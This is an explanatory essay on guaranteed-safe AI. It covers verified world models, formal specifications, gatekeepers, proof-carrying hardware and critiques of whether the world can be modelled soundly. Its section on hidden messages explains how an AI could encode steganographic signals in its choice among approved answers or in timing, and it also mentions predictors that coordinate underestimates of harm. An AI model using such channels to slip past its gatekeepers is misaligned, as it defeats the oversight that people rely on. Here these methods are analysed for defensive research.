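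An **asymptotic guarantee** means only that an estimate will approach the right answer as computation continues. Suppose a rare fault adds 10 degrees about once in a million steps. A simulation of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault, and would then estimate the risk as zero. A long enough simulation would correct the error, but the operators would not know how long that takes. Some methods also provide a formula for how far off the estimate could still be. For simple sampling, the 3/*N* rule gives a fault rate below 0.3%, at 95% confidence, after 1,000 simulated steps without a fault. This result applies only to the simulated tank.

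Even a yes/no proof leaves some risk if the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose chance of being wrong is at most ε at each of *n* steps. A policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. One response is to approve the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period also makes the proof easier.

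### Where the 2024 paper draws the line

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Weaker level | Middle level | Stronger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
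| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited safety properties | 7: a complete formal account of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

If engineers had audited the equation for the tank, it would be a level 3 world model. The 50-degree limit is a level 3 specification. The proof reaches verifier level 10 because it is short enough for a person to read and check, as that level requires. Level 5 of the world-model scale uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. This level suits properties of pure software, such as a program always returning the larger of two numbers.

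Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. At level 8, a formula gives how much of the range of possible situations the verifier has covered so far. They argue that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, even one too long for anybody to follow, because people need to understand only the program that checks it. They set no numerical threshold for the other two components, but sort existing proposals into those that qualify, those that might and those that do not. A single system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors strictly and the people around it more loosely.

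The paper's own definition is more lenient because it also accepts asymptotic guarantees, which belong at levels 6 and 7. A developer could therefore meet the definition with an estimate that is still far from the truth when the system is deployed. Anyone told that a system is "guaranteed safe" should ask which level its verifier has reached.

Some current guardrails resemble this design but rely on a world model's unverified predictions of whether an action will lead to a risky state. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested such guardrails and found that giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and stricter guardrails could reduce the number of tasks completed and cost much more to run. The results show that adding a world model is not enough by itself to ensure safety,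 but they are not evidence against verified world models.

### Messages hidden in safe answers

A very capable AI system might harm people through what it communicates, even if every answer passes the gatekeeper. It could hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers, a technique called steganography. Suppose the gatekeeper permits the tank's controller to choose any whole number from −5 to +4 at 45 degrees. Each choice among these ten numbers can carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Over 100 steps, the controller could send a message of about 40 characters to anyone who reads the log.

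Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. For example, the designers could ask for the largest whole-number setting that keeps the tank at or below 50 degrees in the worst case. At 45 degrees only +4 qualifies, so the system can only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If requiring a unique answer is too strict, designers can instead limit the entropy of the choice, which measures how much information the choice can carry. Eight acceptable answers would allow up to three bits.

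The defence limits what the system can be used for. Designers must define each task so narrowly that only one answer fits, and the system must prove that no other answer does. This is natural for a question such as which of several routes is shortest, but much harder for a computer program or an engineering design, which could take many good forms. Ammann had not estimated what fraction of economically valuable work would still be possible, and a reader asked her about this in a reply.

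Another reader noted that a system could send signals through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. The proof could also carry signals, since most theorems have many proofs to choose from, so it is safer if only the checking program reads it. The answers to a thousand questions could together carry a thousand bits, and nobody knows how many bits a person could safely receive from a system skilled at manipulation.

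### Proofs that the hardware demands

Several research groups have worked out versions of this architecture that place the guarantee in different parts of the system. Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the check into hardware. Every program would come with a proof that running it will meet a given specification, an idea called proof-carrying code that George Necula introduced in 1998. People would write the specification with help from AI, and an AI system could write the program and the proof, but not the checker. One existing checker, for the proof language Metamath, has only 300 lines of code.

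Such hardware would block unproved programs and could also control drones, laboratory machines or the tank's heater through what Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

They expect that the programs running on this hardware will generally not be neural networks, whose workings seem too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods during training, and AI systems would then translate those methods into ordinary code. Tegmark, in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, uses the term "vericoding" for having an AI write both the code and its proof. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted this way. If he is wrong, the verified programs may be much less capable than the networks they replace, and developers will be tempted to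 use the networks anyway.

An attacker who cannot defeat the proof may attack the device. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want sensors that detect signs of interference, such as unusual temperatures or radiation, and erase the device's cryptographic keys. They acknowledge that an attacker who cannot take over a device might still disable it by triggering the erasure. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in a project list also titled *Provably Safe AI*, name tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and verifiable computing units as the first building blocks.

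If all this worked, no program, even a malicious one, could make the hardware violate its specification. The guarantee assumes that the checker is sound, that each device matches its mathematical description and that the designers have accounted for every physical attack. The specification can be modest. In a reply to Ammann, Omohundro explained that a provably safe DNA synthesiser would make only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof would show that the machine makes only listed sequences, and the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless.

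### Dalrymple's gatekeeper

Dalrymple's plan keeps neural networks in the deployed system but makes them easier to verify. Advanced AI models help human experts write a world model and a specification. They also search for proofs and supply the starting point for a special-purpose network trained to be verifiable. That network then runs the power grid or the tank. Teams of people audit the world model, because every proof depends on it.

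A typical certificate would show that if condition A holds now, the probability of B at a later time is within a certain range. For the tank, it might show that if the temperature is at most 45 degrees now, the chance of it being above 50 degrees in ten steps is at most 1%. One useful type is the barrier certificate, a quantity that no permitted step can move past a fixed boundary. For the tank, the quantity is the temperature and the boundary is 50 degrees. A specification could also compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. It might limit the chance that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

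The plan includes a backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees in more kinds of situations. Dalrymple aims for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9. A level 9 verifier produces a sound bound on the network's chance of breaking its specification over a limited period, while a level 7 verifier produces only an estimate that becomes reliable with enough computation, though its search concentrates on the worst cases. Dalrymple originally considered only sound bounds but widened the range after consulting other experts.

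The guarantee assumes that the auditors have left nothing important out of the model. To reduce the risk of omissions, Dalrymple looks for applications in systems that scientists already understand in principle and can measure in enough detail, and where tiny differences in starting conditions do not dominate the outcome. The difficulty should come mainly from the number of components, as in balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

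### Bengio's cautious predictor

Yoshua Bengio's version uses many world models, so people do not have to settle on one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a set of theories of the world that are all equally compatible with the evidence. One of them is correct, but nobody knows which. If the system rejects any action whose risk exceeds a set limit under any of the theories, the true risk of the actions it allows can never exceed that limit. In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the method ignores those that have become too implausible.

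Suppose nobody knows how large the tank's disturbances can be. They stay within 1 degree of zero under one theory, 2 degrees under a second and 5 degrees under a third, with all values in the range equally likely. Each theory starts with a probability of one third. Three disturbances in a row are then within 1 degree of zero. This is most probable under the first theory, so the theories' probabilities become about 88%, 11% and 0.7%. The AI system now proposes +4 when the tank is at 45 degrees, which will overheat the tank if the next disturbance is above 1. The chance of that is zero under the first theory, 25% under the second and 40% under the third. The average, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is only about 3%, so a gatekeeper that used it might permit the action.

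The cautious gatekeeper uses the highest risk among the theories that are still plausible. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gatekeeper always keeps the true theory, so its risk estimate is never below the true risk. In the tank example, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. With α just under that value, the gatekeeper drops the third theory and estimates the risk at 25%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, so the gatekeeper keeps the third theory and its estimate is 40%. After six small disturbances, the gatekeeper would also drop the second theory at 95% confidence and would permit +4.

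This result holds even if the observations depend on one another. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule that uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk. That rule gives a correct upper bound after enough observations, but the theorem does not give the number required.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list from the start. If the tank has a faulty valve that none of the three theories allows for, the bound is not guaranteed to hold. A realistic system would also have far too many theories to examine, so a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

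Bengio and colleagues tried their gatekeepers in a simple game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and the game "exploded" if a reward was too large. They ran 10,000 episodes for each gatekeeper. With a very small α, the cautious gatekeeper rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment supports the theorem's logic but offers little evidence that the extra caution is worthwhile.

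It also showed that risk accumulates when a gatekeeper approves actions one at a time. Even a gatekeeper using the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. If each of 25 actions carries that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The predictor itself could also be dangerous if training gave it goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training process meant to prevent this. The process would label most training text as something that somebody claimed, so that the predictor treats it as evidence about the world and does not learn to imitate the speaker. It would also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. At runtime, a guardrail compares the predicted probabilities of harm if the system answers and if it stays silent. If the difference is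 too large, the system withholds the answer and can switch to a safe fallback.

Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. They argue that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a harmful scheme required 20 separate underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, it would arise by accident once in 10^20 attempts. But a network's errors are often related, and a single bias could produce all 20. The theorem therefore assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them much. The main open question is whether real training meets those conditions.

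The theorem does not cover misuse of an honest predictor or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures harm by what the available evidence supports, which may differ from the truth. Bengio and colleagues do not supply a finished method for labelling the training text. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with partly independent controls. For example, before an agent installs a software patch, the predictor would estimate the benefits and harms, and other parts of the system would run their own checks.

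### World models that an agent learns and verifies

Any fixed model will eventually become inadequate for an agent that works in a changing environment. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience and verify them as they go. The agent would build a simplified model of its surroundings, and a verifier would check the agent's behaviour in that model. The system would also estimate the abstraction error, or how far the simplified model may differ from reality.

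In the tank, the agent might learn from data that disturbances stay within 1 degree, with a possible error of 0.3. The gatekeeper would have to allow for 1.3 degrees and would reject +4 at 45 degrees until more data reduced the error. Delgrange's own example is a warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but it has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified because the model has so little data about it.

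Before changing its behaviour, the robot could apply a rule called safe policy improvement. Under this rule, the robot keeps every world model consistent with its data and accepts the change only if the new behaviour is at least as good as the old under all of them. This resembles Bengio's committee, but it guarantees only that the robot will not get worse, so a robot that was already unsafe could remain unsafe.

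For completely new situations, Delgrange suggests that a language model write a small world model as a program. A model checker, software that examines a system's possible behaviours, would test the program against the specification and return any counterexamples. The language model would revise the program, the robot would try out the resulting plan, and the cycle would repeat with the new observations. If someone blocked a corridor, the robot could update its model within a few attempts, without retraining.

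The system would guarantee that the agent meets its specification to within the measured error of its model. This requires an error estimate that stays valid as the agent's behaviour changes, but current methods often assume that the data always come from the same source or that the agent has already explored everywhere. Researchers have demonstrated some of the parts separately, including learned models with measurable errors, but the complete system is still a research proposal. Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that verification may be too slow to repeat so often and that small errors may grow as the cycle continues.

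## Can the world be modelled well enough for a proof to hold there?

A verifier can only show that an action is safe in the world model, so anyone who relies on the result has to believe that the model fits the world. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that, for the threats people worry about most, nobody will be able to build such a model in the near future. Ammann, who wrote a reply, considered his essay one of the two most substantive criticisms of guaranteed safe AI she knew of.

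Dickson began with a success for formal verification. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to explore every reachable state of part of the landing computer's design. This ruled out design errors in that part for all permitted inputs, but it did not cover the descent, or even a short circuit or faulty transistor in the computer itself. Dickson noted that about half of all Mars missions had failed, and that programming and software faults accounted for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. An average over past missions is a poor guide to any particular lander, but the example shows how little of a physical mission such a proof covers.

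### Cells, brains and machines

Most of the serious threats involve people, and Dickson thought that strong guarantees about those threats would require precise models of human bodies and minds. He argued that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterial cell with about two billion atoms, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

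Researchers at the same university have since simulated the complete cycle of a bacterium with a pared-down genome, including its growth and division (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*). Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, and that the simulated cycle's length was on average within two minutes of the real one.

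The simulation ran about 80 times slower than the real cell. Simulating 36 trillion such cells in real time would take about six quadrillion processors, and human cells are far larger and more complicated. The simulation also averaged the behaviour of molecules instead of following every atom. It is an impressively good estimate, but it is not a sound model, because nobody has proved a limit on how far a real cell can depart from it.

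Even a perfect simulator has to start from the right state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a map of an entire brain unlikely in the next few decades.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer such facts from data and make cautious allowances for what remains unknown. Dickson replied that collecting this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

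He also asked how a buyer could tell that a proof describes the machine in front of her. A DNA synthesiser might come with a proof of safety and still have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Somebody would have to take it apart to find out, and a person using a chatbot on a distant server cannot do that. Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof certificate to a specific device, and that designers can protect the hardware against tampering. This solves part of the problem. A valid signature shows who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but someone trustworthy still has to check that the factory built what the proof describes.

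### How vague can a useful model be?

Ammann's main reply is that Dickson's objections apply to exact predictions, while a safety guarantee needs only limits on what can happen. A model can be imprecise as long as it is sound. The designers of the temperature-controlled tank, for example, had to know how large a disturbance could be, but not its cause or the exact starting temperature. The monitor and backup controller are there in case the model is wrong.

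Ammann's example of a simple model that works is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. The designers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound.

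The tank example shows when a sound model becomes too vague to use. Suppose the tank's contents spoil below 45 degrees, so the controller must keep the temperature between 45 and 50. If disturbances can reach *D* degrees in either direction, the next temperature may fall anywhere in a range 2*D* wide, whatever the controller does. That range fits between the limits only if *D* is at most 2.5. The controller has some leeway if the designers can justify a *D* of 1, but if the smallest value they can justify is 3, the gatekeeper forbids every action even though the model is sound.

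A verifier can also add imprecision. Omohundro gives the example of subtracting a number from itself. A simple verifier that uses only the fact that *x* lies between 0 and 1 will treat the two *x*'s as unrelated and calculate that *x* − *x* lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods track such connections, but tracking all of them quickly requires too much computation as the number of quantities grows.

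People are especially hard to over-approximate. A model that includes everything a person might do can work for drivers, because a car can only turn and accelerate so fast, but it works badly for people who use a chatbot's answers. Dickson pointed out that someone might post an answer online, use it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. If the model includes every possible use, nearly any answer has a harmful one, and the gatekeeper has to block nearly all answers.

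Software that communicates with other software raises the same problem. A commenter on Dickson's essay described a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database and triggers an unknown bug there. To rule this out, a verifier would need a model of every system the program might contact, including flaws that nobody has found. If the model instead allowed those systems to react in any way, the program could not safely contact them.

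Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots. Like Dalrymple, she recommends it for systems that scientists already understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where individual people's choices tend to average out.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing library and turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood systems when they discuss feasibility, but to near-future AI in general when they argue that the work is important. He called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations that still permit something useful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that a world model only shifts the problem to convincing people that the model matches reality. He would rather developers list specific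 threats and ask why each one would or would not cause harm.

His complaint about feasibility and importance is fair, since a verified controller for a power grid would be little evidence that anyone could verify a general-purpose assistant. But moving a problem into an explicit world model can make it easier, because outside experts can examine and attack the model, and developers can reuse it for many systems. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

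Proponents of such proofs also argue, more boldly, that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument overlooks that an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose one that depends on predictable things, while a defender needs a model that covers every plan, in a form that people can check.

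### What a small chance of error does to a guarantee

By the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε per step, a provably safe policy stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 0.001, the bound falls as follows:

| Steps | Lower bound on the probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

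A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the bound at 99% for a year, or about 31.5 million steps, ε would have to be about three in 10 billion. By the 3/*N* rule, establishing this only by watching the tank would take more than nine billion steps without a model failure, or about 300 years. The proof saves engineers from testing the controller for that long, but they may have to test the model for a similar time instead.

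Designers can reduce ε by making the model allow for larger disturbances. Suppose the tank's disturbances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees. They would exceed 1 degree slightly less than once in 1,000 steps, but exceed 2 degrees only about once in 40 billion. A model with the 2-degree limit would easily meet the target for a year, and the controller would lose only one degree of permitted heating. The bell curve is the weak assumption, because nobody has measured how often such extreme disturbances occur, and a stuck valve would not follow the curve.

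The formula gives a minimum, so the true probability of safety may be much higher. Many departures from the model do no harm, and a monitor may detect others in time for the backup to take over. But a monitor is little help if the first departure is catastrophic. If an intelligent opponent looks for situations in which the model is wrong, a value of ε that engineers measured under normal conditions would be too low.

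Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model of the world, and a monitor checks whether that model still holds. He has a better case against the word "guaranteed", which many people will take to mean that no monitoring is needed.

### Three ways to control a DNA synthesiser

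How hard the world is to model depends heavily on what the proof is supposed to show. DNA synthesisers make DNA to order, and a terrorist might use one to produce a virus that an AI system had designed. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that with provably safe infrastructure these machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an AI system that verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

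Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both understood this as a proposal to predict harm from the sequence. Dickson thought it would require simulating entire bodies, and pointed out that the same DNA might do harm as a virus's genome or after someone inserts it into a human cell. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal called for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He said scientists do not know the function of about 40% of the RNA in people. Their objection succeeds against this version of the proposal, because nobody has a model that could support such a proof.

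Ammann defends a narrower check. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so she would pair every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, she would model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. If none could, the virus could not infect people. Ten viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins would make 30,000 pairs to model, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body.

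This check is deliberately too strict, and Ammann acknowledges that it would block some helpful gene therapies. She suggests loosening it by developing antibodies in advance against each suspect protein and refusing only the sequences for which nobody can find an antibody. She accepts that all this is beyond current capabilities. The check would also have to account for proteins that open a cell only by acting together, and even then it would not cover poisons that act from outside the cell.

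Checking a sequence against the approved list that Omohundro says he and Tegmark had in mind requires hardly any biology, because a computer can do it by comparing letters. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a related option, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This would give researchers more freedom than an approved list, but it would not stop a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to forbid.

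An approved list avoids that risk but restricts research. There are 4^1000 possible DNA sequences 1,000 letters long, a number with more than 600 digits, so any list will leave out almost all of them, including many that researchers will want. Omohundro suggests that a committee could approve new sequences and sign them digitally, much as committees already approve work in high-security laboratories. Hatfield-Dodds has challenged advocates to write a world model and a specification that would block unsafe outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on gene editing and preventing pandemics. With an approved list, the committee would have to make that difficult judgement.

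### Is known physics enough?

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. In the comments, Omohundro replied that physics does have a complete set for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The claim applies to energies below about 10^11 electronvolts (a chemical bond involves less than 10) and excludes extreme places such as the surroundings of black holes. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument, and propose that the specification require a system to stay within conditions where the theories are known to be accurate.

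One commenter offered to bet at high odds that some everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. The commenter argued that nobody can calculate everyday events directly from the Standard Model, so nobody would know if turbulence contradicted it. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, fit them to measurements and build in large margins for whatever they cannot model. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen ice could not work out how water freezes under pressure.

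Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, agreed with Omohundro about the physics. Physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and why they can ignore it. Two very different ways of measuring the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism agree to about one part in 100 million. The commenter expected that the Standard Model would give the correct freezing point of water if computing power were unlimited, but probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

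Omohundro also argued that a proof does not require simulation. For example, when a weight of mass *m* swings on an ideal spring of stiffness *k*, its total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes, where *v* is the speed and *x* the distance from the resting point. So *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long the weight swings. A critic thought such neat results were very unlikely for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of such systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still set limits and prove that the systems stay within them.

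Goertzel raised a different concern, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This is a minor worry for something like a power grid, because new theories have usually agreed with the old ones wherever people had already tested them. The gap between fundamental laws and engineering models is a bigger problem, since a proof about a real machine nearly always starts from the engineering model.

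Omohundro proposed starting from rules that engineers already trust. An AI system could design a bridge and supply a machine-checked proof that the design follows every rule in the engineers' handbooks. A critic replied that he could easily design a bridge that followed every rule and still collapsed, because the rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said the models must eventually include their attacks too.

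The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof would be impossible from basic physics but trivial from a circuit diagram, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, but can limit their probability and the damage they do. His answer is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which failures the model should include.

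### Valid proofs with false assumptions

A proof that is valid for a model may not hold on a real computer if the model leaves out part of the physics. Proofs about software normally assume ideal memory, which keeps whatever a program stores there. In some memory chips, however, a program that repeatedly accesses certain cells can flip bits in nearby ones. Attackers can use this technique, called Rowhammer, to extract cryptographic keys. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. This is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that extend down to the physics of the device.

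Cryptography depends on mathematical assumptions. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is very hard, such as factoring huge numbers, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

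The announcement matters for provably safe hardware because the provable contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro propose can use cryptographic signatures to control what a device may do. Suppose a DNA synthesiser provably rejects every order that lacks a valid signature from the biosafety committee. If someone learned to forge the signature, the proof would still be correct, but the synthesiser would make whatever the forger ordered. A monitor that checked signatures the same way would not detect the forgery. The companies have not disclosed whether the weaknesses affect signatures.

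The error formula does not describe this kind of failure well. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses have always existed, so any model that assumed they were absent was wrong from the first step, in every device that used it. If designers think there is a 5% chance that such an assumption is false, the proof cannot give them more than 95% confidence, however briefly they run the system.

Replacing one assumption often means accepting another. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in production. Some cryptography needs no unproved assumption about hard problems, but Omohundro notes that it is less convenient. A one-time pad, for instance, requires a secret key as long as the message. With other cryptography,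 the two companies write, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Proofs that depend on such cryptography therefore rely partly on past tests.

### A bet on a lock

Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has made a public bet with Hatfield-Dodds about a much smaller physical system. The project list that Goldhaber and Omohundro published that year included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". They agreed on these terms:

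- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification does not show that nobody can mechanically pick it, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the lock passes that stage, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
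- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each man gives half his stake to a charity they both accept.

The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys with the same protection, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. A member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong agreed to arbitrate. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000, so the bet was worth taking if he thought he had more than about a 9% chance of winning.

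Readers noticed that "pick" would be hard to define. One asked about a device that opened the lock without damage but in a way no locksmith would expect. Another thought that finding a sound definition was a large part of the challenge, and that the bettors should let the arbiter judge whatever definition the eventual proof used.

Goldhaber later lowered his estimate to below 10%, though he did not concede. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. No qualifying lock appears to have become public by 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win. If he wins because nobody seriously tried to build the lock, the result will be stronger evidence that such projects struggle to get started than that a verified lock is impossible.

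## Can "safe" be written as a formal specification?

A verifier with a perfect world model can still certify a dangerous system if the specification is wrong. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts its waiting list by urgency, and the specification requires only that each patient on the output list is at least as urgent as the next. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification, because an empty list has nobody out of order, but it drops every patient.

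The designers could add that the output must contain the same entries as the input. If they write this rule in terms of sets, which ignore repeats, a program may still merge two identical requests for a blood test into one. The rule therefore has to count how often each entry appears. Even then, the program may always put the later of two equally urgent entries first, and the specification allows this unless somebody notices that order of arrival matters and adds a rule for it.

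People tend to notice when a specification is too strict, because the verifier rejects programs they know to be good. If the specification is too loose, the verifier may certify a bad program, and people then have no reason to look further.

### From keeping a distance to preventing harm

Designers of a self-driving car might start with the rule G(distance ≥ 2), which requires the car to stay at least two metres from the nearest object at all times. G means "always" in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A car that never leaves an empty field satisfies this rule, so the designers add F(arrived), which requires the car to arrive eventually. On a busy road no controller can guarantee the two-metre distance, because a cyclist may ride right up to a stationary car, so the designers must decide which encounters count against the car. They can settle such questions because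 distance and speed are quantities engineers know how to define, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing specifications of this kind as routine in automated control.

Security properties are harder to formalise well. "Nobody can log in without the right password" is easy to write formally, but a system that rejects everybody satisfies it. Secrecy is harder because it involves comparing runs of a program. If two runs differ only in the secret, an outsider should see no difference between them. Even an ordinary login screen breaks this rule, since an attacker whose guess is rejected learns that the password is something else. The specification therefore has to state how much the system may reveal. For example, if there are a million equally likely passwords and the system allows ten guesses, an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in.

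"Never harm a person" is harder still to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person and their circumstances, so the rule needs an extremely detailed world model. A weaker rule would forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but verifying it would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about whether some events count as harm.

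### A causal definition of harm

Philosophers have found serious problems with defining an act as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. On this definition, the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway. The definition also implies that Batman harms Robin if he decides not to give him a set of golf clubs. The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded that harm was a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that people should replace it with concepts that avoid such problems.

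Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, tried to rescue it. They start from a causal model, a set of variables with equations that describe how each depends on others. They give every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and add a default utility, roughly what the person can normally expect. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome is worse than the default;
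- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation replaces the act with the alternative and recalculates the outcome, and it may hold other variables at their actual values. If the cannonball's failure to kill Batman stays fixed, he survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Under the default, Robin is not harmed by getting no golf clubs, because he had no reason to expect any. The default also explains why withholding a tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

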